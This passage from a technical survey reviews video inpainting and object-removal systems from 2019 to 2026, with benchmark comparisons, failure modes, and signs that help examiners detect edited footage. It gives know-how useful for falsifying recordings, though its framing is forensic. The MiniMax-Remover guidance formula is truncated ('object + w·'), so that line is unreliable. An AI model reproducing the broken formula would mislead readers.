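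If the walker stops on the way and hides the spot for 112 frames, the two sources can be 56 and 57 frames away. The copies are 11.2 pixels too far right and 11.4 too far left, so their average shows every brick twice, 22.6 pixels apart. A program that uses only the nearer source produces a single sharp wall that slides slowly against its surroundings and jumps back halfway through. If the errors instead point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of links, reaching about 0.2 × √56 = 1.5 pixels over 56 links.

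FGVC's candidate weights don't account for this either. Each candidate colour gets a weight of exp(−d/0.1), where d is the largest round-trip error anywhere along its chain. A chain with d = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with d = 0.5 gets 0.007. The formula strongly favours chains without a bad link, but a chain with 56 slightly wrong links gets the same weight as a chain with only one, if their largest errors are equal.

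Research on tracking points through video deals with the same problem. *MFT* (2023) notes that one poor link in a chain damages every later position. Comparing two distant frames directly avoids drift, but according to *AllTracker* (2025) this becomes harder as the interval widens, because perspective, light and shapes change. MFT compromises by combining links of different lengths. If the link lengths double up to a maximum of 32 frames, three links (32 + 16 + 8) cover a gap of 56 frames.

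FGVC had already added direct links for another reason. When a person walks, the background repeatedly shows between the legs, but each passing leg breaks the chain of neighbouring frames, so the chain can't reach some background that is visible a few frames away. FGVC connects every frame directly to the first, middle and last frames of the clip, after adjusting for the camera's movement. With the two ordinary chains, this gives each pixel up to five candidate colours. The average score improved only slightly, since ordinary chains are enough in simple scenes, but the visible faults in difficult scenes became much smaller.

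### Four systems from 2019 to 2023

Copying accounts for most of DFVI's accuracy. When Xu and colleagues left out the copying step and relied on the image network and its propagated fills, PSNR fell from 27.50 to 19.43 decibels, which means squared error rose roughly sixfold. DFVI took 8.5 minutes on a test clip, about 20 times faster than the patch copying of Huang and colleagues.

In *Towards An End-to-End Framework for Flow-Guided Video Inpainting*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) criticized DFVI and FGVC for running their stages separately. If the flow is wrong, the copying step takes pixels from the wrong place, the network then uses those pixels to fill the rest, and no later stage can correct the original error. Their system, E2FGVI, trains flow completion, copying and synthesis together, adjusting all three to reduce the error in the final picture.

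E2FGVI copies features, the numbers that a network's filters compute for each small area of the picture, instead of colours. The network samples the position that the flow points to and several others around it, using learned offsets and weights, so it can compensate for slightly wrong flow. With neither flow nor offsets, PSNR was 31.73 decibels. Flow alone raised it to 32.15, offsets alone to 32.17, and both together to 32.35. Replacing the completed flow with flow from the intact video added 0.19 decibels, which suggests that better flow completion could improve this system only a little.

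E2FGVI computes flow at a quarter of the picture's width and height, so each flow value covers a block of 4 by 4 pixels. Zhou and colleagues attribute blurred fills to this low resolution. Memory limits the copying to a short run of frames, although attention can draw on a sample of more distant ones.

ProPainter first copies colours through the whole clip at full resolution, with no learned parts, and then copies features between nearby frames. The second stage receives a map of the links that passed the check, along with the mask before and after the first stage, which together direct it to the areas the first could not fill. Unlike the colour copying in FGVC, the first stage is part of training, so the later stages learn to correct its mistakes. Flow completion is again trained separately, because Zhou and colleagues argue that joint training makes the flow less accurate.

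Removing the colour copying lowered ProPainter's PSNR from 34.15 to 33.05 decibels. Substituting FGVC's version without retraining the rest of the network gave 32.91, worse than no copying at all, because it introduced distortions too severe for later stages to correct.

Attention then refines the result. ProPainter saves computation by skipping parts of the picture that the hole never touches, since the objects in its DAVIS test videos cover only 13.6% of the frame on average. Each layer also uses only every other frame. Full attention would have changed the score by 0.03, to 34.18.

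Zhou and colleagues tested all four systems on small videos of 432 by 240 pixels, with holes that stay in one place on the screen.

| System | Main change | PSNR, DAVIS | PSNR, YouTube-VOS | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFVI (2019) | learned flow completion | 28.81 | 29.16 | 0.837 |
| FGVC (2020) | flow edges, direct links, copied differences | 30.80 | 29.67 | 1.795 |
| E2FGVI (2022) | joint training, copied features | 33.01 | 33.71 | 0.085 |
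| ProPainter (2023) | copied colours and features, sparse attention | 34.47 | 34.43 | 0.083 |

ProPainter's gain over DFVI on DAVIS corresponds to squared error that is nearly three quarters lower. At 864 by 480 pixels, ProPainter took 0.249 seconds a frame, or about six minutes for one minute of video at 25 frames a second. At FGVC's own reported speed of 7.2 frames a minute, measured on different hardware and at a slightly larger frame size, the same video would take about three and a half hours.

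Published scores for the two older systems, DFVI and FGVC, can be too high. Kang and colleagues point out that the released code for both estimates flow from the original frames. That is fair when the aim is to remove an object, but when the test is to restore a hidden part of the video, the original frames contain the answer. On one such test, FGVC's PSNR fell from 32.25 to 31.21 decibels when the flow estimator received the masked frames. Viewers also saw less difference between systems than the scores suggest. When Li and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to compare fills, E2FGVI won a majority against FGVC but was not clearly preferred, despite leading by more than 2 decibels on DAVIS.

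### How copied fills fail

Faults often begin at the edge of a moving object. Xu and colleagues show a case where the completed flow is inaccurate along the edge of a car, and copying along that flow cannot correct the error. Flow estimation also fails when motion is fast. Li and colleagues show that E2FGVI, FGVC and FuseFormer all produce implausible content in shots of a drifting car, where the motion is large and much of the detail is missing.

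Even when the flow is right, pixels copied from a distant frame may not fit. If the camera has moved closer since the source frame, a copied window can be too small or the wrong shape for its new place. If the exposure has changed, the patch is too dark or too bright. Kang and colleagues correct both faults by first copying a strip 17 pixels wide beyond the edge of the hole, where the true colours are known. The differences between the copied and true colours show the type of error, and a network uses them to predict the correction inside the hole. On their test with moving holes, the correction raised PSNR from 34.04 to 36.80 decibels. It works less well on thin holes, where the strips from neighbouring edges overlap.

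A mask that fits the object too tightly contaminates the fill. Qi and colleagues tested copying on 80 real scenes, each filmed with and without an object. The masks covered the objects but not their shadows and reflections. The squared difference between the two recordings was about four times as large within 8 pixels of the hole as it was further away, and the copying methods carried that discoloured rim into the fill. Widening the holes by 16 pixels improved ProPainter's PSNR on the original hole by 4.4 decibels. A tight mask could therefore cause a dark smear that stretches inward from the border of a suspected removal.

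A method that looks at too few frames can also erase something it was meant to keep. In a clip that Kang and colleagues show, one camel partly hides another. When attention-based networks removed the front camel, the rear one disappeared as well, because their small set of reference frames did not show enough of it. In a disputed recording, a second person could vanish in the same way, even if no one had selected them for removal.

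When nothing in a scene moves, no other frame shows the hidden background, so there is nothing to copy. ProPainter beat E2FGVI by 1.46 decibels on DAVIS but by only 0.72 on YouTube-VOS, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the many nearly motionless scenes in YouTube-VOS. In one of its own examples, FGVC filled a large stationary hole with implausible content.

A fill can also vary too little over time. Qi and colleagues measured how much each point in the hole changes from one frame to the next, after allowing for motion. Where no frame showed the missing content, ProPainter's fills changed about half as much as the real video, with an error of 0.71 against 1.47. Real footage has grain and small variations in light that a smooth patch lacks. An examiner could look for a region that varies less than similar surfaces nearby, although heavy compression also flattens texture.

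Copying still does better than newer generators when the background reappears quickly. For hidden content visible within five frames, Qi and colleagues measured 22.9 decibels for a high-resolution version of E2FGVI and at most 20.4 for three diffusion removers, though the best of these was nearly level on LPIPS. Across the whole hole, the diffusion removers also had two to four times ProPainter's frame-to-frame error, but they did better on LPIPS where the hidden content was more than 30 frames away or never visible. Some recent systems therefore combine the two approaches. *Seen-to-Scene* (2026), which extends a video beyond its original borders, copies what other frames show and generates the rest with a diffusion model.

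## Generating content that no frame shows

Where no frame shows the background, diffusion models can generate a convincing wall or hedge, while propagation methods leave a blur. How well the result fits the scene depends partly on how the model receives the known pixels.

### Restoring the known pixels at each step

An ordinary diffusion model generates a whole picture and has no input for a mask. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) uses one for inpainting without retraining it.

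Their method mixes the clean picture x₀ with random noise ε, as in the earlier noising formula but with different weights. At noise level t, the picture is

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

where ā_t falls from 1 at level 0 to almost 0 at the highest level. Suppose brightness runs from −1 to 1, a pixel has the value 0.5, and the noise there happens to be −1. At ā = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. At ā = 0.96 it is about 0.29, much closer to the original.

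The program can therefore work out what the known pixels would look like at any noise level. RePaint starts from pure noise and repeats three operations to get from each level t to the next one down:

1. Add noise to the original picture to bring it to level t − 1, and take the known pixels from it.
2. Let the model remove a little noise from the current picture, and take the hole from the result.
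3. Combine them as (1 − m)·known + m·generated.

The noise levels have to match because the model learned to clean pictures that are equally noisy everywhere. The original RePaint paper gives the known pixels the noise of level t, but *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies RePaint to dead regions of a particle detector, uses the matching level, as described here. No noise remains after the last step, so the known pixels come out unchanged.

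Used this way, RePaint tends to produce the right texture in the wrong arrangement. In one example, it filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. Lugmayr and colleagues explain that the program adds noise to the known pixels without regard to what the model has drawn in the hole, and that later steps can change the picture less and less. To address this, they add noise back to the combined picture and remove it again, which gives the hole and its surroundings more chances to adjust to each other.

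RePaint's standard setting has 250 levels, jumps back 10 levels at a time and cleans each stretch 10 times, which takes roughly ten times as much computation. Taking smaller steps instead doesn't help much. With four times the computation, smaller steps lowered LPIPS from 0.168 to 0.161, while going back and cleaning again lowered it to 0.134. *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Rout, Parulekar and colleagues, 2023) later proved for a simplified linear case that RePaint has a bias that hampers recovery of the true picture, and gave a version without that bias.

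For wide holes in photographs of faces, viewers preferred RePaint's fills to LaMa's in 58% of comparisons, even though LaMa's were closer to the hidden originals (an LPIPS of 0.045 against 0.059). When only the central sixteenth of the picture remained, they preferred RePaint's in 75% of comparisons, though these were again further from the originals.

### Models trained with the mask

RePaint works with a mask of any shape, but its model receives the surroundings only with noise added. At ā = 0.01, the original picture is scaled to a tenth of its value and the noise is nearly at full strength, so the model starts to lay out the contents of the hole when the surroundings are barely readable.

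Most current video models avoid this because they receive the mask and the clean known pixels at every step. Taking these inputs requires another round of training, and the masks used in that training influence what the model generates.

Masks taken from other videos and placed at random over a training clip rarely match any object in it, so the model learns to continue the background. It learns to draw an object in the shape of the mask if the masks closely fit real objects. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) designed *MTV-Inpaint* to do both. When the two tasks shared all their layers, the model sometimes inserted an object where it should only have completed the scene. Giving each task its own attention layers improved both.

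### Latents and changes outside the hole

A few seconds of video contain too many pixels for a diffusion model to process directly, so a separate network, the encoder, compresses the video into a smaller grid of numbers called latents. For example, it might store each block of 8 by 8 pixels over 4 frames, which is 768 colour values, as 16 numbers. The diffusion model works on the latents, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

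Attention then compares latents across all frames in the clip. If every latent attends to every other one, doubling the number of frames quadruples the number of comparisons, which is one reason models handle only short clips.

Compression at this rate loses information, so small lettering or a distant face can look slightly different after encoding and decoding, even if nobody edited anything. A block at the edge of the hole also mixes known and missing pixels, and the decoder can spread changes in the hole to the pixels next to it. *TurboClear* (2026), a paper on removing objects from still images in a single step, lists unintended background changes among the problems of such models.

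A program can repair this by pasting the original known pixels over the decoded ones. If the decoder has brightened a wall from 120 to 126, pasting without blending leaves a visible step at the edge of the hole. DiffuEraser, a video model from 2025, blurs the mask before combining the pictures, so the wall's brightness changes gradually, through values such as 121.5, 123 and 124.5. This leaves a narrow band of pixels that are partly original and partly generated. A program can instead restore the known content in the latents, as RePaint does with pixels, but this is less precise, and Yang and colleagues saw unnatural edges with this method.

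If someone pasted the original pixels back outside the hole, an examiner who has a second copy of the footage should find that the two differ mainly in and around the hole, apart from changes caused by later compression. Without that step, the whole frame has passed through the decoder, and the copies may differ everywhere.

### Four video models compared

*DiffuEraser* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines copying with generation. ProPainter first fills the hole to produce a draft. The program then runs the diffusion process backwards on the draft, turning it into noise that keeps the draft's layout, and adds this to the starting noise. A branch of the network processes the masked frames, and attention layers link the frames across time. The researchers trained the network on 3.2 million short clips with random moving masks. Adding the draft suppressed unwanted objects and patches of raw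 noise, such as one that had appeared above the horizon in a shot of the sea.

In a series of examples in the DiffuEraser paper, the model produces more texture than ProPainter. However, on real scenes with a known background, the later paper *From Draft to Draft-Free* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of 28.64 decibels for DiffuEraser and 30.97 for ProPainter alone. DiffuEraser's refinement of the ProPainter draft therefore made the result less accurate on average.

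*VideoPainter* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small second network, the context encoder, to a large video generator that is left unchanged. The encoder copies the generator's first two layers, about 6% of the generator's size, and passes on features only from areas that are purely background. The system needs a caption. By default, an image inpainting program fills the first frame and the generator continues from it. Other AI models produced the masks and captions for the 390,000 training clips. Thirty participants judged VideoPainter's video quality the best of four methods in 87% of cases. However, the benchmark largely required generating objects described in a caption, which a propagation method such as ProPainter cannot do.

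*VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model for inpainting, extending, recolouring and many other edits. The model takes text, frames and masks, and encodes the content to change separately from the content to keep. The developers trained it on automatically segmented videos and combined tasks at random. On a small set of inpainting clips, VACE scored higher than ProPainter on automatic measures, 72.05% to 70.15%, but viewers rated ProPainter slightly higher on average, 3.11 out of 5 against 3.00.

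Zi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniMax-Remover*, designed a model only for removal and dropped the text prompt. They first trained it on 2.5 million pairs of videos and masks. At this stage it made two predictions at every step, one for background and one for an object in the shape of the mask, and moved the result away from the object:

result = object + w·

where a w above 1 exaggerates the difference. This doubled the computation, and the model still sometimes redrew the object it was meant to erase.

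These failures depended on the starting noise. Zi and colleagues therefore trained the model to remove the object even when they had altered the noise to push it towards the original video. The training examples came from 10,000 successful removals that people had picked from 17,000 attempts. Training on this "bad noise" raised the success rate on the DAVIS videos from 72% to 91% at 50 steps. The finished model needs only one prediction per step and can work in as few as 6 steps.

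| System | Design | Training data | Success, DAVIS | Success, Pexels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPainter | copying and attention | ordinary video with moving masks | 56.7% | 35.5% |
| DiffuEraser | diffusion from a copied draft | 3.2 million clips | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| VideoPainter | separate context encoder | 390,000 captioned clips | 18.0% | 48.0% |
| VACE | one model for many edits | automatically segmented videos | 8.9% | 49.5% |
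| MiniMax-Remover | 6 steps, no text | 2.5 million pairs, then 10,000 selected removals | 82.2% | 76.5% |

Zi and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using OpenAI's o3 language model to judge whether each object was gone. The ranking therefore favours a tool built for removal. VideoPainter and VACE can also add things to a scene, and a model trained to put objects into holes is more likely to leave one there. The 6-step version of MiniMax-Remover ranked first with both o3 and viewers, who chose it in 58% of the DAVIS cases and 62% of the Pexels cases.

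### Edits that redraw the whole frame

In VACE, the mask determines how much of the original frame is kept. The model edits only the region the mask marks, and if the mask is all ones, it regenerates every pixel and uses the original frames only as a guide. Instruction-based editors often use no mask. A user types a request such as "remove the man by the door", and the program may return a new version of the entire frame.

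Bian and colleagues measured how much several programs changed outside the area to be edited. UniEdit and DiTCtrl, two editors from 2024, scored 9.96 and 9.30 decibels on PSNR, which corresponds to a typical error of 80 to 90 brightness levels out of 255. VideoPainter scored 22.63 decibels, or about 19 levels. The background in these results no longer matched the recording, although part of the error can come from a slight shift of the whole scene, which PSNR penalizes heavily. Newer editors may do better.

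A program asked only to remove a logo could also change a face or a number plate, and the person who used it could present the video in good faith without noticing. If that person says "I only removed the logo", they are describing what they asked for, so an examiner still has to check the rest of the frame.

Some object removers also change pixels outside the mask on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give their model the full video so that it can also erase an object's shadow and reflections (*From Understanding to Erasing*). Pasting the original pixels back outside the object's mask would restore the shadow.

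### Clips longer than the model's window

DiffuEraser processes video in windows of 22 frames. A ten-second shot at 25 frames a second has 250 frames, so it needs at least 12 windows, and without overlap a new one begins every 0.88 seconds. The model can invent different content in each window. If the person being removed stands in front of a wall throughout the shot, the model may fill the gap with a light switch in one window and bare wall in the next.

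A common remedy is to let the windows overlap and average the frames they share. This turns a jump into a fade, so the light switch slowly disappears. Li and colleagues found that overlap alone could not fix the large changes between DiffuEraser's windows. Their program also shifts the windows by half their length at every other denoising step, so that the boundaries don't always fall on the same frames. Before the main run, it fills a sample of frames from the whole shot in a single window and uses them to guide the rest. The result still changes gradually from the first frame to the last, because the fills at the two ends don't quite match.

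Yang and colleagues compared four ways of handling long clips when inserting an object. They measured how similar each frame stayed to the first, using videos averaging 70 frames.

| Method | Similarity to first frame | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All frames at once | 90.18 | longer than the training clips, needs much memory |
| Overlapping windows, averaged | 88.40 | patterns change between distant windows |
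| Each clip continues the last frame of the one before | 90.15 | errors accumulate |
| Spaced anchor frames first, then the frames between them | 90.59 | none reported in this test |

The differences between these methods are small, but their ranking makes sense. With overlapping windows, distant parts of the video share no frame. In a chain of clips, each clip carries over the errors of the one before, so an inserted person or vehicle can slowly turn into a different one, a fault known as identity drift. Anchor frames set the appearance at both ends of every stretch.

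To limit drift, VideoPainter gives each clip access to the features of the previous clip's filled region. In long videos, this raised the score for how well the filled region matches its caption from 20.68 to 21.54. The increase is weak evidence of a stable identity, since a caption such as "a man in a coat" would fit many different men.

An anchor also preserves any invented detail it contains, such as a door that never existed. An examiner can look for background that changes at regular intervals, but a well-anchored fill may not have these changes.

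### Removal in one step

An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise. Its first step gives a blurred average of many possible pictures, and each further step narrows the possibilities. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to produce in one step what the original model, the teacher, produces in many.

Chen and colleagues started with a teacher that refines ProPainter's drafts in 50 steps. During distillation, they gave the teacher the true background instead of the flawed draft, so the student had a more reliable target. They then replaced ProPainter with a small network that takes 0.02 seconds to roughly fill the latents from visible areas.

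The finished one-step model fills 25 frames of 480 by 720 pixels in 1.05 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. ROSE, a remover that uses 50 steps, takes 45.76 seconds. Encoding and decoding bring the one-step model's total to just under 10 seconds and account for most of that time.

On scenes from RORD, a collection that also supplied training videos, the one-step model scored 31.56 decibels and MiniMax-Remover scored 30.60, though MiniMax-Remover did better on a measure of how realistic the videos look. On a benchmark that the one-step model had not trained on, the two scored nearly the same, at 26.57 and 26.63 decibels respectively. Chen and colleagues list blur in some scenes as a remaining weakness.

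*StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) removes objects from a video while it is still arriving. Its one-step model processes 26.06 frames a second on an H200, a newer processor, with a delay of 0.87 seconds. In the same comparison, MiniMax-Remover ran at 5.36 frames a second, ProPainter at 3.92, DiffuEraser at 1.93 and VACE at 0.57. StreamErase had the highest PSNR on the ROSE benchmark, at 32.79 decibels, but its training pairs also came from the ROSE dataset. On another benchmark it scored 22.49, slightly below the 22.79 of EffectErase, which runs at 1.51 frames a second.

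StreamErase keeps up with the stream by attending only to the first frames, which it keeps as a permanent reference, and to a fixed number of recent ones. Dong and colleagues report stable quality in 30-second videos. A program this fast could alter a camera's feed before any recorder stores it, leaving no unaltered original.

A streaming model can't use later frames, though. Suppose the person being removed stands in front of a poster for the first 12 seconds of a shot, then walks away. A program with the whole recording could in principle copy the poster from the later frames, but a streaming program has to invent that part of the wall until the person moves away and gradually uncovers the real poster. A background that changes as though something unseen had moved out of the way is a useful sign that an object was removed.

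### Invented objects, flicker and unsupported detail

Generators sometimes add things that nobody requested. Yang and colleagues found that CoCoCo, a model trained only to insert objects, tended to put unneeded elements into holes that needed plain background. A strange object in a disputed recording could therefore be a by-product of removing something else, so its presence doesn't show that anyone meant to add it.

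Scenes where several objects move in front of one another are also difficult. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the removed object partly hid a dolphin. ProPainter, MiniMax-Remover and both versions of the new model failed to restore the dolphin completely. Where an object hid most of the background throughout a clip, ProPainter left blurred textures and MiniMax-Remover left noise.

Part of the extra flicker in diffusion fills is avoidable. Qi and colleagues found that the extra frame-to-frame error of three diffusion removers was largest in areas whose true background was visible within five frames. Replacing the generated pixels with colours from those frames cut LPIPS in the recoverable parts of the hole by a quarter to two fifths. DiffuEraser's copied draft did not solve the problem. On this nearby content, DiffuEraser did worse than E2FGVI by about the same margin as MiniMax-Remover,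 which has no draft. Attempts to feed observed colours into the sampling process do not yet work reliably without access to the clean video.

Unsupported detail is harder to recognize because it can be sharp and steady. When Yang and colleagues tested scene completion, their model's textures resembled the original more closely than ProPainter's (LPIPS 0.043 against 0.053), but its individual pixels were further off (PSNR 27.52 dB against 28.62 dB). This hardly matters for a lawn, but a generator can also produce a legible house number or a distinct face in a window that has no connection to the scene. Enlarging or sharpening the picture will only make the invented detail clearer.

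## Object masks, shadows, reflections and inserted objects

Most object-removal tools need a mask for every frame. Tracing an object by hand through a ten-second shot at 25 frames per second would take 250 outlines, so editors leave most of the tracing to a segmentation model, a network that separates an object from its surroundings. Meta's SAM 2 is a common choice. The user clicks on the object in one frame, and the model outlines it there and tracks it through the rest of the clip.

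### Mask errors

Trackers make mistakes when something passes in front of the object, when the object moves fast or resembles its neighbours, and around fine structures such as hair. In *EffectLearner*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used SAM 2 to prepare test clips, then inspected every clip for lost objects, missing parts and masks that had spread into the background.

A mask that is too tight leaves a rim of the object outside the hole, and this rim can discolour the fill. A mask that is too loose covers some of the background as well. For example, a rectangle around a person with outstretched arms also covers parts of the wall behind them, and a program that blanks out the hole has to replace those recorded parts with an estimate. The rectangle may also cover part of a bystander.

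An object can reappear in frames where its mask is missing. Hu and colleagues show clips in which SAM 2 briefly lost track of the object and existing removal methods left some of it visible. At 25 frames a second, one such frame lasts 0.04 seconds, so a viewer could easily miss it at normal speed.

Hu and colleagues also deleted masks at random. One version of their model has a branch that learns to locate the object by itself and accounts for the current noise level. On 50 real clips, this version's PSNR fell from 30.02 decibels with complete masks to 27.42 with half of them missing. With a simpler branch that ignored the noise level, PSNR fell from 29.50 to 25.07. The full system can sometimes remove an object from a whole clip when given a mask for just one frame, but it may then erase other things too.

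Even complete masks can fail when the object moves fast. Video diffusion models often compress four frames into one set of latents, and some programs keep the mask of only one of the four. Suppose a car 60 pixels wide moves 50 pixels a frame. Over four frames it crosses a strip 60 + 3 × 50 = 210 pixels wide, but a mask from one frame covers only 60 of them. Hu and colleagues instead combine the masks,

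M = max(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄)

so a position belongs to the hole if the car covers it in any of the four frames. The combined mask is too loose for each single frame, but they found almost no harm to the rest of the picture. Ordinary test clips rarely contain such fast motion, so the change hardly affected scores on them. It did help three older removers when Hu and colleagues kept only every second or fourth frame of the clips.

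### Effects outside the outline

Even a perfect mask covers only the object itself. People and things also cast shadows, appear in mirrors and on wet ground, and give off light. Glass and smoke change the look of whatever is behind them. A person may push a curtain aside, and boats and cars leave wakes and dust that remain after they pass. If a removed person was holding a guitar or stopping a ball, the guitar should fall and the ball should keep going.

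An inpainting method that changes only the pixels inside the mask can't remove an object's reflection or its shadow on the pavement if they fall outside the mask. *Generative Omnimatte* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows such models filling in a plausible background but leaving the removed object's shadow and reflection.

Someone could widen the mask to include the shadow, but they would have to find every effect in every frame, and they would lose real information. Suppose sunlit paving has a brightness of 150 and a crack in it 120. If a shadow lets through 60% of the light, the camera records 90 and 72. Dividing by 0.6 restores both values, crack included. If the mask covers the shadow, the program has to invent the paving, and the crack may disappear. (Real shadows have soft edges and often a different tint, so a single factor rarely works everywhere.)

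### Training on scenes with and without the object

A network can learn to remove an object's shadow by training on pairs of videos that show the same scene with and without the object. Earlier pairs were often made by pasting a cut-out object into another video, but a cut-out casts no shadow. For *ROSE*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2025) rendered 16,678 pairs in a game engine, where a script can hide an object and leave everything else unchanged. Each pair lasts six seconds and comes with an exact mask.

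ROSE also receives the whole video, including the object to be removed, whereas many inpainting models receive video with that area blanked out. The network needs the object in its input to recognize the object's reflection. This change alone raised the average PSNR from 27.28 to 30.84 decibels, and from 22.63 to 28.45 on scenes with mirrors.

An extra branch predicts which pixels the removal should change. Its training target is

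d = 1 where ‖x − x̃‖ > 0.09, and 0 elsewhere

where x is the video with the object and x̃ the one without it. The map d therefore covers the shadow and the reflection as well as the object. Miao and colleagues also trained ROSE on shrunken, enlarged and rectangular masks, and on single points, to prepare it for careless users. On their benchmark, where the masks are exact, this lowered the average to 29.89 decibels, and the extra branch then brought it up to 31.12.

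| Type of scene | ROSE, PSNR | ProPainter, PSNR | DiffuEraser, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few effects | 36.60 | 32.00 | 30.93 |
| Shadow | 33.79 | 30.24 | 29.00 |
| Light source | 30.07 | 23.43 | 22.65 |
| Reflection | 27.73 | 26.94 | 26.29 |
| Mirror | 28.35 | 22.12 | 22.12 |
| Translucent object | 31.43 | 29.89 | 28.45 |

The test scenes came from the same rendering process as the training scenes, which favours ROSE. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 remover also erases effects outside the mask, filmed 40 real scenes with and without a moving object. ROSE lost most of its advantage on these scenes, scoring 26.46 decibels against 25.42 for ProPainter and 26.79 for DiffuEraser.

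### Learning removal and insertion together

For *EffectErase*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 pairs of videos, 145 hours in total, partly from real scenes. They filmed 293 places from tripods, using an app that locked focus and exposure so that the two recordings in each pair would differ only in the object and its effects. They then added artificial pans and zooms.

Their model learns to remove an object from one video of a pair and to insert it into the other. Both tasks change the same pixels, so the model should pay attention to the same places. A term in the training loss enforces this:

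KL(d‖a₁) + KL(d‖a₂), with KL(d‖a) = Σ d·log(d/a)

Here d is the distribution of the difference between the two videos over the picture, and a₁ and a₂ are the distributions of the model's attention during removal and insertion. If half the difference lies on a person and half on their shadow, KL is 0.51 when 90% of the model's attention is on the person and 10% on the shadow, but only 0.02 when the split is 60/40. Unlike ROSE's map of ones and zeros, d also includes how strong each change is, so a faint shadow counts for less than a dark one.

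On 43 test pairs from their own collection, EffectErase scored 23.75 decibels and ROSE scored 22.97. The attention term added 0.61 decibels to a simpler version of the model. Giving the model a picture of the object as part of its instructions added another 2.08 decibels.

EffectErase's score on ROSE's benchmark is less certain. Fu and colleagues report 32.16 decibels, but Liu and colleagues measured 26.94 and Wu and colleagues 27.01. The three papers' scores for ROSE itself are much closer, ranging from 30.47 to 31.13. The two later figures for EffectErase come from competitors, but they are so close to each other that Fu and colleagues' figure looks too high for the released model.

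### Layers that carry their own shadows

Lee and colleagues split a video into a clean background and one transparent layer for each object, with the object's shadow and reflection in the same layer. A model called Casper first removes every object to produce the background. It then runs once for each object and removes all the others. For two people, this takes three runs. Comparing each single-person video with the background gives that person's layer:

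video = α·layer + (1 − α)·background

where α is the layer's opacity. The shadow on the paving becomes a black layer with an opacity of 0.4, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 150 = 90.

Casper's mask labels each area as remove, keep or uncertain. The background is labelled uncertain because it may contain effects of either the removed objects or the remaining ones. Lee and colleagues found that the video generator they started from already linked shadows to objects, since its attention at a shadow's position pointed towards the object that cast it, so they could train Casper on only 1,639 examples. Casper was slow, taking about 12 minutes for 80 frames at 224 by 128 pixels before enlargement. On the real scenes filmed by Liu and colleagues, Generative Omnimatte scored 26.82 decibels, about the same as DiffuEraser.

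The layers also let an editor move an object or change its timing while keeping its shadow attached. A correct shadow is therefore weak evidence that a person was there at that moment.

### Removing what an object did

If someone removes the middle tiles from a video of a row of falling dominoes, the later tiles should stay standing. Ordinary object-removal tools leave them falling with nothing to push them. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained a model, *VOID*, to change what happens after the removal as well. They simulated about 1,900 scenes of colliding objects, then ran each simulation again from the same starting positions without one or more of the objects. Another 4,500 pairs of videos show people handling things and what happens to those things without the person.

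VOID first asks a language model that can also process video which objects the removal would affect. A segmentation model outlines them, and the language model marks on a coarse grid where they might go instead. The resulting mask has four values:

- pixels of the object to remove
- pixels of other things that the removal affects
- pixels where these two overlap
- pixels to keep

The third value is needed, for example, when a ball should keep flying through the place where a child caught it in the original footage. The diffusion model then generates the new motion. Objects often bend or stretch at this stage, so VOID can run a second time, starting from noise that follows the motion from the first run.

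Motamed and colleagues showed 25 people the results of seven systems, with five scenes per person. VOID won 81 of the 125 comparisons, the commercial editor Runway won 23, and Generative Omnimatte won 14. ROSE won two, and ProPainter and MiniMax-Remover won none. VOID also made a balloon float away after removing the person holding it, although its training pairs contained no floating objects.

These votes measure how realistic the scene looks. Nobody filmed what the balloon would have done, so there is no true version to compare with. In disputed footage, such an edit would change what other people and objects appear to do, so an examiner could not assume that everything outside the removed figure still moves as the camera recorded it.

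### Inserting an object

Insertion reverses the task, and the new object has to bring its effects with it. It also needs the right size. For a simple camera,

height on screen = f·H/Z

where H is the object's real height, Z its distance and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.8 metres tall is 300 pixels high at 6 metres and 150 at 12 metres. Someone who walks from one point to the other must shrink by half, with their feet on the ground all the way. A lamp post 4 metres from the camera should hide part of them as they pass behind it. Their bright side must face the same way as everyone else's, and their steps must match their speed.

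*PISCO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes cut-outs of the object for one or more frames and generates the rest. The model also receives estimated distances for the background and the object, which help it decide what should be in front. In training, it sometimes received a complete cut-out while the target video showed the object partly hidden, so it had to learn what to cover. Gao and colleagues also changed the lighting on some cut-outs, because otherwise the model kept the cut-out's original light even where it clashed with the scene.

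The PISCO paper tested its method on 100 videos by removing an object and then inserting it again. FVD, like FID, falls as the result becomes more like real video.

| Cut-outs supplied to the larger model | FVD, whole video | PSNR, inserted object |
|---|---|---|
| First frame | 337 | 30.61 |
| First and last frames | 204 | 33.58 |
| Five frames | 136 | 35.94 |

The object can drift from its intended path when a cut-out is supplied only for the first frame, and a second cut-out largely prevents this. VACE scored 371 on FVD, even though it had a mask for every frame. However, its whole-video PSNR was 25.55 decibels, closer to the original than PISCO's 24.81 with one cut-out.

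The test may be somewhat too easy, because Gao and colleagues used ROSE to create the empty backgrounds, and any faint shadow ROSE left behind would show the model where to draw the new one.

### What removers still leave behind

Tests of physical consistency are still small. Wu and colleagues rendered 33 pairs with moving objects, most of which have several effects at once. They measured a 3.8-decibel lead for ROSE over ProPainter on ROSE's own benchmark, but only a 0.5-decibel lead on these scenes. Their remover, EffectLearner, uses a language model to work out an object's effects before a diffusion model erases them. It scored 29.52 decibels, against 25.96 for ROSE, but they had trained it on 11,048 examples from the same rendering process.

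They also asked 20 volunteers to rate results on 70 real clips from 1 (failure) to 4 (nearly perfect).

| Method | Object removed | Effects removed | Background kept |
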